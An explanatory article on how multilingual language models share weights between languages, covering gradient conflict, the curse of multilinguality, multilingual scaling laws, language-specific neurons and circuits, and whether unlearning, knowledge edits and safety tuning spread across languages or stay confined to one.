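# Capacity sharing between languages and the locality of safety interventions

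## What does it mean for an intervention to stay local in a multilingual model?

A multilingual language model is one neural network that reads and writes many languages. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents (pretraining), then train it further to hold conversations and follow instructions. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two Swiss models pretrained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of that text was not in English. The data for the conversational stage covered only 149 languages. Alibaba (2026) counts 201 languages and dialects for its Qwen3.5 models, up from 119 in the previous series.

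Most of these languages contribute very little text. Languages are called high-resource or low-resource according to how much text is available for training. Much of that text comes from web pages, and W3Techs, in *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), put English at 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0 and German at 5.9. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's resource class. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) lists Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, in the same class as Hebrew, two below French and Japanese. A language's data share, or fraction of the training text, also varies a good deal between models because developers can depart from the web's proportions. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the multilingual portion of the Ling 2.0 models' training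 text, which covered some thirty languages, came to 4 percent.

A multilingual model handles all its languages with one set of weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the network. Developers do not reserve any of them for a particular language. A Swahili sentence and an English sentence pass through the same layers, and a training step on either one adjusts weights that the other may depend on. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that multilingual pretraining produces internal representations that several languages share, so a model that learns a task from examples in one language can often do it in another, more reliably when the two languages are similar in structure. A drawback of sharing is that languages can compete for the same weights (negative interference). Sharing is also only partial, since some weights matter mainly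 for one language (language-specific subnetworks).

### Three ways of changing a trained model

An intervention here is a deliberate change to the weights of a trained model. The narrowest kind is knowledge editing, which changes one stored fact with a small, targeted weight update. For example, after a country elects a new president, a developer can compute an update that makes the model give the new president's name. *CLM-Bench* (2026) describes locate-and-edit methods as the most effective way to make an edit last. These methods look for where the network seems to store the fact and change the weights there.

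Unlearning trains a model to stop producing specific knowledge. Most methods train the model further on two lists of questions and answers. The forget set holds items the model should lose, and training on it makes the correct answers less likely or "I don't know" more likely. The retain set holds items the model should keep, and training on it continues to reward the correct answers. Farashah and colleagues distinguish data unlearning, which targets particular records such as someone's personal details, from concept unlearning, which targets things like stereotypes or dangerous instructions that can't be traced to a single document. Because unlearning is defined by what the model outputs, its weights may still hold a fact it has stopped producing.

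Safety tuning is further training that makes a model refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful outputs. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how they should behave. Researchers often measure the effect of safety tuning by the compliance rate, the fraction of harmful test requests that a model carries out. Safety tuning is not sharply distinct from concept unlearning. Farashah and colleagues unlearn stereotypes by training the model to answer "Unknown" to questions that invite a stereotype, which could reasonably be called safety tuning too.

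### Local in content, local in language

In model editing, locality usually refers to content, meaning that an edit should change its target and leave everything else alone. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) uses four standard measures: efficacy is accuracy on the edited question, generalization is accuracy on paraphrases of it, specificity is accuracy on unrelated questions, and portability is accuracy on questions one step of reasoning away. Specificity measures locality of content. Portability shows that the boundary of the target content is not obvious, because an edit that moves an author's birthplace from Mombasa to Turin should also change the author's country of birth.

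The other sense concerns language. The source language is the language of the data the developer used to make the intervention, and the evaluation language is the one in which someone tests the changed model. Propagation is the intervention's effect on the same content or behaviour in languages other than the source, and confinement is the absence of that effect. Much of the editing literature has not needed this distinction because, as *CLM-Bench* points out, most editing benchmarks cover a single language, usually English.

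The two senses are independent, which gives four cases.

| | Source language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Same content | The change should take hold. Failure: an ineffective intervention. | The right result depends on the goal. Failure if the developer wants propagation: the old answer or behaviour survives. Failure if the developer wants confinement: the change spreads too far. |
| Other content | Nothing should change. Failure: collateral damage in the source language. | Nothing should change. Failure: collateral damage in other languages. |

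Suppose a model can give the birthplaces of two invented novelists, Dorrit Kamau (Mombasa) and Pavel Orsini (Turin), in both English and Swahili. A developer unlearns Kamau's birthplace using only English text, and can then test the result with four questions. If the model still answers "Mombasa" to "Where was Dorrit Kamau born?", the intervention did not work. If it still answers "Mombasa" to the same question in Swahili, "Dorrit Kamau alizaliwa wapi?", the fact remains available to anyone with a translation tool. Asked in English where Orsini was born, the model should answer "Turin", and "I don't know" would suggest that it has learned not to answer questions about novelists' birthplaces. The developer is most likely to skip the Swahili question about Orsini, because all the work was in English and about somebody else, so there seems to be no reason to check.

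Farashah and colleagues report a similar case in Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights. They taught it about fictitious authors, one of whom, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English, the model invented a different prize when asked in English but still named the Goncourt when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it again got the English question wrong, and its French answer was a loop of name fragments that contained neither the fact nor any usable French.

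### When the effect should reach other languages

Most safety goals require interventions to propagate across languages. A person who invokes the right to erasure in European data-protection law wants the information gone in every language. Instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous in Swahili as in English, and an attacker who meets a refusal in one language can try another. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) likewise sets "red-line principles" on severe harms that hold in every deployment, however much a local version adapts to its country. Factual corrections usually have lower stakes, but *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) warns that an edit that fails to transfer may leave users of different languages with inconsistent information, and recommends testing edits in every language in which a model is deployed.

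Some goals require an intervention to stay within one language, because a legal or cultural rule may apply to one community and not to others. OpenAI says that localized systems should respect local laws and reflect local norms, and that ChatGPT will tell users when it leaves something out because of a legal requirement. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of case by tying each topic to one language on legal, cultural, diplomatic or similar grounds. They present this as a stress test of control over how an intervention spreads between languages, and do not claim that these topics should be forgotten in those languages.

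That caution seems right, because languages don't match jurisdictions well. A change confined to German would affect users in Austria and Switzerland who aren't subject to such a rule, and would miss anyone in Germany who types in English. A filter based on the user's location would suit most legal cases better than a change to the weights.

The case for confining an intervention to one language is stronger when the intervention repairs a fault in that language. Wilkins, in *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, retells reporting by Wired that ChatGPT kept assuring Chinese users, in Chinese, that it would "catch you steadily", so often that the phrase became a meme. A developer who trains that habit away would want to change the model's Chinese without affecting how it expresses sympathy in English.

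### The score matrix

Shao and colleagues record scores in a table, A(s,t), where s is the source language and t is the evaluation language. The developer makes a separate changed copy of the original model for each source language, then tests every copy in every language. With ten languages, the table has a hundred cells. The ten on the diagonal, where s and t are the same, show the results in the language of the intervention, and the other ninety show the results in other languages. There is one table for forget items and another for retain items.

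The original model's score in language t can be written A(0,t). For unlearning, the quantity of interest is the drop,

A(0,t) − A(s,t).

On forget items, with t different from s, this drop is propagation. On retain items it is collateral damage, whatever t is. Suppose the developer in the example unlearns a few hundred facts in English instead of one, and gets these invented scores:

| Items | Tested in | Original model | After unlearning in English | Drop |
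|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | English | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Forget | Swahili | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Retain | English | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Retain | Swahili | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

This looks like a success in English, but in Swahili the model has lost more of what it should have kept than of what it should have lost. The same layout works for the other interventions with small changes. For an edit, the score on the target items is the rate at which the model gives the new answer, so the score rises when the edit propagates. For safety tuning, it is the compliance rate on harmful requests, and harmless requests that the model should still answer replace the retain set.

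In a matrix of real results, a drop in score is hard to interpret without the starting score. Xiang and colleagues taught a model its facts in English only, after which it scored 93 out of 100 on the forget items in English but only 15 in Russian. Unlearning in English then lowered its score by 90 points in English and 9 in Russian. The 9-point drop is more than half of the model's original Russian score, so the effect was less confined to English than the raw drops suggest. Farashah and colleagues deal with this by reporting the ratio of the score after unlearning to the score before. Shao and colleagues instead teach the model every fact in all ten languages first, so that it starts with a substantial score in each. The drawback is that a fact learned separately in ten languages may be stored differently in the weights from a fact learned in one language and transferred to the others.

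The right target score for an unlearned model is sometimes above zero. Shao and colleagues trained a comparison model that never saw the forget items, and it still scored 0.21 on them by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the expected answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Wrong answers often share a few words with the right ones, so an unlearned model that scores far below 0.21 has probably lost more than the facts in question. No such comparison model exists for the goal of confinement, because a model that learns a fact in nine languages may well be able to state it in the tenth.

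The choice of retain items matters too. Shao and colleagues pair each target with a close neighbour and match the questions fact by fact. For example, they pair Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, another major Atlantic storm of 2024. This test is harder than asking about unrelated subjects, and fairer if damage falls mostly on nearby knowledge.

With SimNPO, one of the six unlearning methods they tried on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average ROUGE-L score on forget items outside the source language fell from 0.77 to 0.16. That is close to what a developer would want if the aim is to remove a fact everywhere. But the average score on neighbouring facts also fell from 0.76 to 0.43 in the other nine languages, while in the source language it went from 0.76 to 0.78. When the team ran the same method on topics where forgetting was supposed to stay in one language, it spread anyway,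 and the average score on forget items in the other languages fell from 0.81 to 0.15. This is not very surprising, since in both settings the method used data in the source language only and received no signal about whether the forgetting should spread.

The English and Swahili questions about Kamau plausibly depend on some of the same weights, so changing those weights for one language changes the answers in both. But questions about Orsini also depend on many of those weights. An English retain set lets training undo the harm to answers about Orsini in English, but nothing does this in Swahili. If the two languages used entirely separate weights, the damage would stay in English, but so would the intended change to answers about Kamau.

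## When do languages compete for a model's capacity?

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. For each batch of text, the training program computes the loss, a number that is high when the model predicted the text badly. It then computes the gradient, whose entries give how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. English and Swahili batches produce different gradients. If their entries for a weight have opposite signs, moving that weight to improve the model's English makes its Swahili worse.

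The effect of a whole step depends on the sum over all weights. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, use a standard approximation. When training takes a small step on language i, the loss in language j changes by about

ΔL_j ≈ −η (g_i · g_j).

Here η is the step size, g_i and g_j are the gradients for the two languages, and the dot means the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If the sum is negative, the loss in language j rises. Dividing the sum by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Researchers call a negative cosine gradient conflict.

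### An example with two weights

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a gradient of (4, 3) for English and (−4, 3) for Swahili. Each gradient has length 5 and their dot product is −16 + 9 = −7, so the cosine is −7/25, or −0.28. With a step size of 0.01, a step on English lowers the English loss by about 0.25 and raises the Swahili loss by about 0.07. A step on Swahili has the same effects with the languages swapped. After one step on each, both losses have fallen by about 0.18. The first weight is back where it started, so all the improvement comes from the change in the second.

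Adding a third weight to the model lets each language have its own weight instead of sharing the one on which their gradients conflicted.

| | English gradient | Swahili gradient | Cosine | Fall in each loss after one step on each language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weights | (4, 3) | (−4, 3) | −0.28 | 0.18 |
| Three weights | (4, 0, 3) | (0, −4, 3) | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The model now learns both languages faster, and the weight they still share helps with both. Languages compete for capacity in the sense that a bigger model has more room for arrangements like this, although training is not guaranteed to find one.

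Some training methods remove the conflict directly. PCGrad, for example, subtracts the part of the English gradient that opposes the Swahili gradient. In the two-weight example, this turns (4, 3) into (2.88, 3.84). A step along the new gradient lowers the English loss by 0.23 instead of 0.25 and leaves the Swahili loss unchanged.

Hoang and colleagues used such methods to measure how much conflict hurts performance in practice. They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion weights on the same examples translated into eight languages. In Llama-3-8B the cosines between languages were often negative. In Qwen3-8B, which started out better at most of these languages, they were mostly positive, with occasional sharp conflicts. The conflicts were concentrated in certain layers, often the early or late ones. PCGrad and two related methods, applied separately to blocks of weights, raised average scores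 in the eight languages by 0.8 to 1.8 points over ordinary fine-tuning with balanced data. Conflict during fine-tuning therefore lowers performance modestly.

### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau and colleagues introduced the phrase "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). They found that adding languages to a single model could improve performance in low-resource languages and hurt it in high-resource ones. *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between transfer and dilution. Adding similar languages with more text helps a low-resource language at first, but past some point each further language lowers performance in every language.

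Most early reports of negative interference concerned high-resource languages. In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) also looked for it in low-resource languages. They trained small models on Wikipedia text, either in one language or in that language plus English, and compared them on tasks such as finding the names of people and places in a sentence. On that task, the bilingual models did worse in five of the six languages, including low-resource Hindi and Telugu. Telugu had 300,000 sentences against 44.6 million for English, and its score fell from 82.1 to 76.2 out of 100. Swahili, which had even less text, gained a point.

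Overfitting probably explains the Swahili result. After a few epochs of training, the Swahili-only model's predictions on new text started to get worse, as happens when a model memorizes a small corpus. To check this, Wang and colleagues cut the French corpus to 100,000 sentences. With the full corpus, the French-only model scored higher on French than the bilingual model (88.0 against 86.5), but with the reduced corpus the bilingual model scored higher (83.2 against 81.7). The bilingual model's English score was almost the same in both cases. Whether a language gained from sharing a model therefore depended on how much text it had itself, while the size of the French corpus had little effect on the harm to English.

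They also computed gradient cosines every ten steps of pretraining. Early in training, the cosine was positive between two batches of English, negative between French and English, and lower still between Arabic and English. Arabic and English Wikipedia cover different subjects, which may explain part of the gap. *Gradient Vaccine* (2020), a study of translation models for 25 languages, avoided this problem by computing every gradient on the same 3,000 sentences.

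Conflict between languages suggests that they might do better with some weights of their own. Wang and colleagues pruned each bilingual model separately for its two languages (see the next section) and found weights that mattered for one and not the other. They then gave each language its own copy of the feedforward layers, which make up a large part of the network. This removed most of the interference, raising the average score for finding names from 84.7 to 86.5, close to the monolingual models' 86.9. But it also removed most of the transfer between languages. When they fine-tuned the models on English examples and tested them in the other language, the average score was 13.8 with separate layers, down from 57.4 with shared ones. This test is similar to a test of propagation.

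In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) studied which features of a training set-up produce interference by comparing models that translate from English into several languages with models that translate into only one. When they kept the amount of other-language data fixed and split it among one, four or fourteen languages, the number of languages made hardly any difference to a language with plenty of data. Similarity between languages also had a small effect. Spanish did about as well alongside Chinese as alongside French, unless there was very little Spanish data.

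Interference depended on the size of the model, the amount of data in the tested language, and that language's share of the total. In one case, 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up a fifth of the data. Interference was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million weights and absent at 176 million. At 705 million, the other languages helped. Shaham and colleagues concluded that severe interference occurs mainly when a model is very small for its data.

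*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) covers 250 languages. For a language with a billion tokens of its own, adding a billion tokens in other languages hurt the largest model's performance in that language as much as removing 63 percent of the language's data. In the smallest model, the effect was equivalent to removing 88 percent. All the models were small by current standards.

Adding languages can also hurt performance for a reason unrelated to capacity, because under a fixed training budget each new language leaves less text for the others. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) rules this out for models that read text as images. The experiments kept the data and computation for each language constant, and performance in the four original languages still fell on all five benchmarks as more languages were added. A larger model more than made up the loss.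 *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies the correction of nonstandard spelling. With twelve languages, performance had dropped by about 40 percent when total data grew with each language and by about 52 percent when the total was capped, so most of the drop occurred even without reducing the data for each language.

### How much one language helps another

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) studied these questions together on a much larger scale. They did 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights, using text in more than 400 languages and testing in 48. Among other things, they measured how much training on one language helps or hinders another.

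Their measure, the bilingual transfer score, starts with a model trained only on the target language t, for 42 billion tokens. They then train a second model on an even mixture of t and a source language s, and count the tokens it needs to reach the same loss in t. (Source language here means the language added in pretraining, not the language of an intervention.) The score is equivalent to

BTS(s→t) = 2 − d_bi / d_mono,

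where d_mono is 42 billion and d_bi is the number of tokens the bilingual model needed in both languages together. Half of the bilingual model's text is in t, so if s neither helps nor hurts, it needs 84 billion tokens and the score is 0. A model that got there in 63 billion would score 0.5, and one that took 105 billion would score −0.5.

The published matrix covers 38 languages, or 1,444 ordered pairs, but the team measured only 80 to 90 of these pairs directly. To estimate the rest, they continued training a multilingual model on one language at a time, recorded how the loss changed in every other language, and used these changes to predict the scores. The predictions explained 85 percent of the variance in pairs held out for checking. That is accurate enough to show broad patterns, but any single score could be quite wrong.

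Related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped each other most. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages. Pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that do not. Both averages are negative, so a typical pair interferes even when the script is the same. Sharing a language family had a separate effect. Help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, the score from A to B had almost no correlation with the score from B to A (−0.11), although pairs with the same family and script, such as French and Spanish, were fairly symmetric.

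The evidence on similarity is less consistent than these results suggest. Similarity mattered little in translation with plenty of data, and *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* found that adding similar languages harmed high-resource languages slightly more than adding dissimilar ones. Longpre and colleagues suspect that languages in the same script benefit mainly from sharing word fragments in the model's vocabulary. Results from the pixel models fit that explanation. These models have no such vocabulary, and adding languages in a familiar script hurt their performance as much as adding new scripts. If the explanation is right, the script effect reflects how models split up text more than whether they store the same knowledge for different languages.

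### A scaling law that counts languages

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. To include the number of languages, Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each, and fitted

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β.

L is the loss in one language, K the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, and the last is the loss due to limited data. With K = 1, the formula reduces to a standard law for a single language.

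The fit gave φ = 0.11, so the model-size term grows as languages are added. This is the curse of multilinguality in its narrow sense. The fit also gave ψ = −0.04, so the data term shrinks slightly. This is positive transfer, in which text in other languages makes up for some of the text a given language lacks. If K quadruples while N and D stay the same, the model-size term rises by about 16 percent (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16) and the data term falls by about 5 percent (4^−0.04 ≈ 0.95).

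Suppose a developer wants to quadruple the number of languages without making any of them worse. Several combinations of extra weights and extra data would do it. If the original model made the best use of its computing budget, the cheapest combination restores each term to its old value separately. For the model-size term, this requires

(4K)^φ / N′^α = K^φ / N^α, so N′/N = 4^(φ/α).

The same reasoning gives D′/D = 4^(ψ/β) for tokens per language. With the fitted exponents, the developer needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Because four times as many languages share those tokens, each gets 2.74/4 = 0.685 times as many as before, about 32 percent fewer. For example, a model with 1 billion weights and 10 languages at 10 billion tokens each would grow to 1.4 billion weights and 40 languages at 6.85 billion tokens each. Training compute is roughly proportional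 to weights times tokens, so it rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74 ≈ 3.8, slightly less than the fourfold increase in languages.

The curse is mild by this account. Longpre and colleagues also report that, for a given total of training tokens, the number of languages affects the loss far more than model size does, which seems to contradict the translation experiments. The results probably differ because the teams kept different quantities constant. Dividing a fixed total evenly among more languages leaves less text for each, whereas Shaham and colleagues kept the amount of Spanish the same. The law avoids this confusion by counting tokens per language. Its main simplifications are the assumptions that languages are sampled equally, which few developers do, and that training never repeats a text, which is unrealistic for languages with little text.

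### Revisions to the law in 2026

Languages are not interchangeable, so a law that only counts them can mispredict loss. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 50 percent Chinese, 49.5 percent Spanish and 0.5 percent Japanese text, and another with the Spanish and Japanese shares swapped. The formula above predicts the same Chinese loss for both models, because they had the same size, the same number of languages and the same amount of Chinese. But the model with more Japanese did much better in Chinese, probably because Chinese and Japanese share so much vocabulary.

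Cao and colleagues' own law replaces the count with a weighted sum, in which each language's share of the data is multiplied by an estimate of how much it helps the target language. These estimates are Shapley values, a tool from game theory, and roughly measure how much the loss falls when a language joins the mixture, averaged over all the combinations of other languages it could join. The pattern of helpful and unhelpful pairs was nearly identical in models of 50 million and 243 million weights. This is compatible with Longpre and colleagues' finding that languages interfere less in larger models, because Cao and colleagues compared the relative strength of different pairs after rescaling, not the overall level of transfer.

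The formula also extrapolates badly to larger numbers of languages. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) refitted it to their own models with up to 50 languages and used it to predict the loss of models with 200. The typical error was 0.63. It was 0.04 for the law they propose, which discounts repeated text and lets the benefit of extra weights vary with the number of languages. The older formula's error was only about 0.1 on held-out models that were larger or had more experts, so the main problem seems to be the number of languages. The quadrupling example is therefore safest within the range it came from, 4 to 50 languages.

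Dag and colleagues also studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks of weights (experts) and send each token through only a few of them. They compared the loss in the same 12 languages when a model trained on those alone and when it trained on 200, with equal text per language. The extra languages raised the loss by 0.080 in ordinary models and by 0.014 in models with 32 experts, an 83 percent smaller increase. In the largest ordinary models, training on 200 languages gave a lower loss at first and a higher loss only later in training.

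Averages can hide declines in individual languages. In one case, Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages and used 1.92 times the computation, which returned the average loss in the original 50 to its old level. But 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before. A configuration with 2.32 times the computation restored all of them.

None of this shows that competition is unavoidable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep them all well organized. The paper still observes a curse of multilinguality in practice, and finds that it depends on data, computation and the test used. The theorem does not cover how many weights a model needs for each language's grammar and vocabulary.

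### Why training loss does not predict where an intervention spreads

The approximation at the start of this section also applies to interventions. If a developer unlearns Dorrit Kamau's birthplace in English, the effect on the Swahili question depends on the product of two gradients, one for the English unlearning step and one for the Swahili answer. Gradients for general English and Swahili text are a poor substitute for these. In the two-weight example, the general gradients conflict overall but have the same sign on the second weight. If the birthplace depends only on that weight, unlearning it in English also removes it in Swahili. If it depends only on the first weight, where the general gradients have opposite signs, the same step makes the Swahili answer more likely.

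Low interference is also ambiguous. Two languages may interfere little because they use different weights, which should favour confinement, or because they use the same weights in compatible ways, which should favour propagation. Wang and colleagues produced both situations. Separate feedforward layers reduced interference, but transfer from English fell from 57.4 to 13.8. Small language-specific modules, trained so that the shared weights would work better for every language, reduced interference by nearly as much, but transfer rose to 61.5. A developer could not have inferred the direction of the change in transfer from the drop in interference alone. For the same reason, lower interference in larger models does not show whether interventions in them are more local, a question for a later section.

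Longpre and colleagues came closest to testing an intervention when they continued training a multilingual model on one language and measured the effect on others. But they measured average loss on ordinary text. A model could lose a fact or stop refusing harmful requests in Swahili with little change in its average loss, because either would make up a tiny part of that text.

Under the approximation, a single small training step on English changes the Swahili loss by as much as an equal step on Swahili changes the English loss. The transfer scores are far from symmetric, so the difference must build up over many steps, perhaps because the model has more left to learn in one language than in the other. Unlearning and safety tuning also take many steps, so even if a change made in English reaches Swahili, a change made in Swahili may not reach English.

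## Which parts of a model are shared between languages?

Researchers have looked for the weights that languages share by deleting weights a language can do without, recording which neurons fire on text in each language, and tracing the steps the model takes from a question to its answer.

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters as a list of numbers called its representation, which every layer updates. Within a layer, attention heads copy information between token positions, and a feedforward block then processes each position separately. The feedforward block contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number called its activation. The representation that leaves the last layer determines the next token.

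### Pruning masks

A pruning mask marks every weight in a model as kept or deleted, and the kept weights form a subnetwork. In *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022) looked for masks in mBERT, a 110-million-weight model pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They trained the model on a task in one language, deleted the tenth of its weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values, and repeated. After five rounds, half the weights remained, and in nearly every case they could still learn the task about as well as the full model.

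To compare two languages, they divided the number of weights that both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps. Two random masks that each keep a fraction p of the weights would overlap by

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p),

which is a third when p is one half. At the other extreme, repeated runs on the same language gave overlaps of 92 to 99 percent. Overlaps between different languages were clearly lower than that, though Foroutan and colleagues still describe them as high.

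A more direct test is to train one language inside another's subnetwork. When predicting missing German words, the German subnetwork reached a perplexity of 3.51 (lower is better), the English one 3.83 and a random one 9.65. The English subnetwork therefore keeps most, but not all, of what is needed to model German. When the team deleted 80 percent of the weights instead of half, subnetworks transferred considerably worse between languages, presumably because a very small subnetwork has room for little beyond its own language and task.

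Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023), in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, masked whole attention heads instead of single weights. They fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-R on 2,000 examples in each of five languages, found a mask for each language, and estimated which training examples had most influenced each correct prediction. Their influence score sums the product of gradients described in the previous section over the course of training. When they ran the model with a language's own mask, that language's share of the 100 most influential examples usually rose, by 1 to 8 percentage points. Random masks for German never raised the German share.

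The masks thus capture some specialization by language, but it is weak. On product reviews, the German mask raised the German share from 33 to 35 percent and the English share from 17 to 24 percent, so it increased the model's reliance on English more than on German.

### Neurons that fire for one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a measure called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through a model and recorded p_k, the fraction of tokens in language k on which a given neuron has an activation above zero. Dividing each p_k by their sum over all languages gives shares p′_k that add up to 1. The measure is the entropy of these shares:

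LAPE = −Σ_k p′_k log p′_k.

It is zero for a neuron that fires in only one language and highest for one that fires equally often in all of them. Tang and colleagues selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest values. They also required a neuron to fire often in at least one language, on more than 51.5 percent of tokens in the case of the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2. Four invented neurons show how the rule works:

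| Neuron | English | French | Swahili | LAPE | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.39 | Specific to Swahili |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 | Shared |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.69 | Specific to English and French, if the cut-off is above 0.69 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.39 | Excluded, because it rarely fires |

For neuron A, the probabilities sum to 0.80, so the shares are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Neuron D has the same shares and therefore the same entropy, which is why the rule needs a minimum firing rate.

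In LLaMA-2, the method found about 23,000 language-specific neurons out of 2.29 million. English had 836, and each of the six other languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,000. Tang and colleagues set these neurons to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. Removing the French neurons lowered the score for French answers from 4.19 to 2.50, whereas removing random neurons had no such effect. But removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score almost as much, to 2.57.

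Some of these neurons may have more to do with writing systems than with languages. Chinese and Japanese, which have many characters in common, shared about a quarter of their neurons. When the team switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered one question in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE to both neurons and learned features, and gives a similar conclusion in its title.

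### Learned features and circuit tracing

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They regard single neurons as a poor unit of analysis because one neuron typically has several unrelated functions. They therefore trained a substitute, made of 30 million features, for the model's feedforward blocks. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, the team computed how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, then grouped features with similar meanings to produce a diagram of the steps to the answer (a circuit). Because the diagram describes the substitute rather than the original model, they checked it by changing the same features in the original.

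They gave the model a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the prompt's language and determined which word for "large" the model produced. Of the 27 features in the groups that looked multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

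The researchers could change the operation, the word it applied to, and the language separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym swap worked only when the new features were about four times as active as normal, so it shows what the circuit can do at unusually high activation.

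However, the features for largeness were connected more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which depended more on additional features that represent the language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of an otherwise multilingual representation. They also warn that their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that one step in this circuit runs through attention, which the method does not trace.

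### Language-specific ends and a shared middle

Languages appear to share more of a model's middle layers than of its early or late ones. In LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. Lindsey and colleagues found that a paragraph and its translation activated many of the same features in the middle of the model and few at either end. A common interpretation is that early layers turn the words of a particular language into a representation of their meaning, middle layers process that representation, and late layers turn the result back into words.

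The masks only partly support this interpretation. Their overlap peaked in the middle layers of mBERT for predicting missing words, but kept rising to the last layer for finding names in a sentence and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The interpretation can still hold if late layers are language-specific because they are where the model produces words, since the other two tasks only require a label that is the same in every language.

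In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested the interpretation on factual recall, which matters most for knowledge editing. They ran a model on an English prompt, copied the last token's representation at some layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a prompt in another language. The output shows what the copied representation contained at that layer.

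Suppose the English prompt is "France's capital is" and the Spanish prompt asks for the official language of France. When the representation copied from the English prompt comes from the middle layers, the model often answers "París", with the Spanish accent. The copy supplies the relation (capital of), but the output language still comes from the Spanish prompt. Now suppose the Spanish prompt asks for the capital of Germany. With a copy from somewhat later layers, the model often answers "Berlin", in its English spelling. This copy supplies both the relation and the output language. It does not yet contain the answer, since the country still comes from the Spanish prompt. In even later layers, the representation contains the answer to the English prompt.

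Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent the subject and the relation in largely the same way across languages, but look up the answer in a language-specific way. The shared steps came before the language-specific one in XGLM and EuroLLM, which have the same general design as current chatbots. In mT5, which has separate stacks of layers for reading input and writing output, information about the relation and the language reached the last token at about the same time.

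The study used only facts that a model could already state correctly in the language being tested. For EuroLLM, that meant 2,332 facts in English and 308 in Korean. The results therefore show how models retrieve such facts, but give little evidence about why so many others are missing in Korean.

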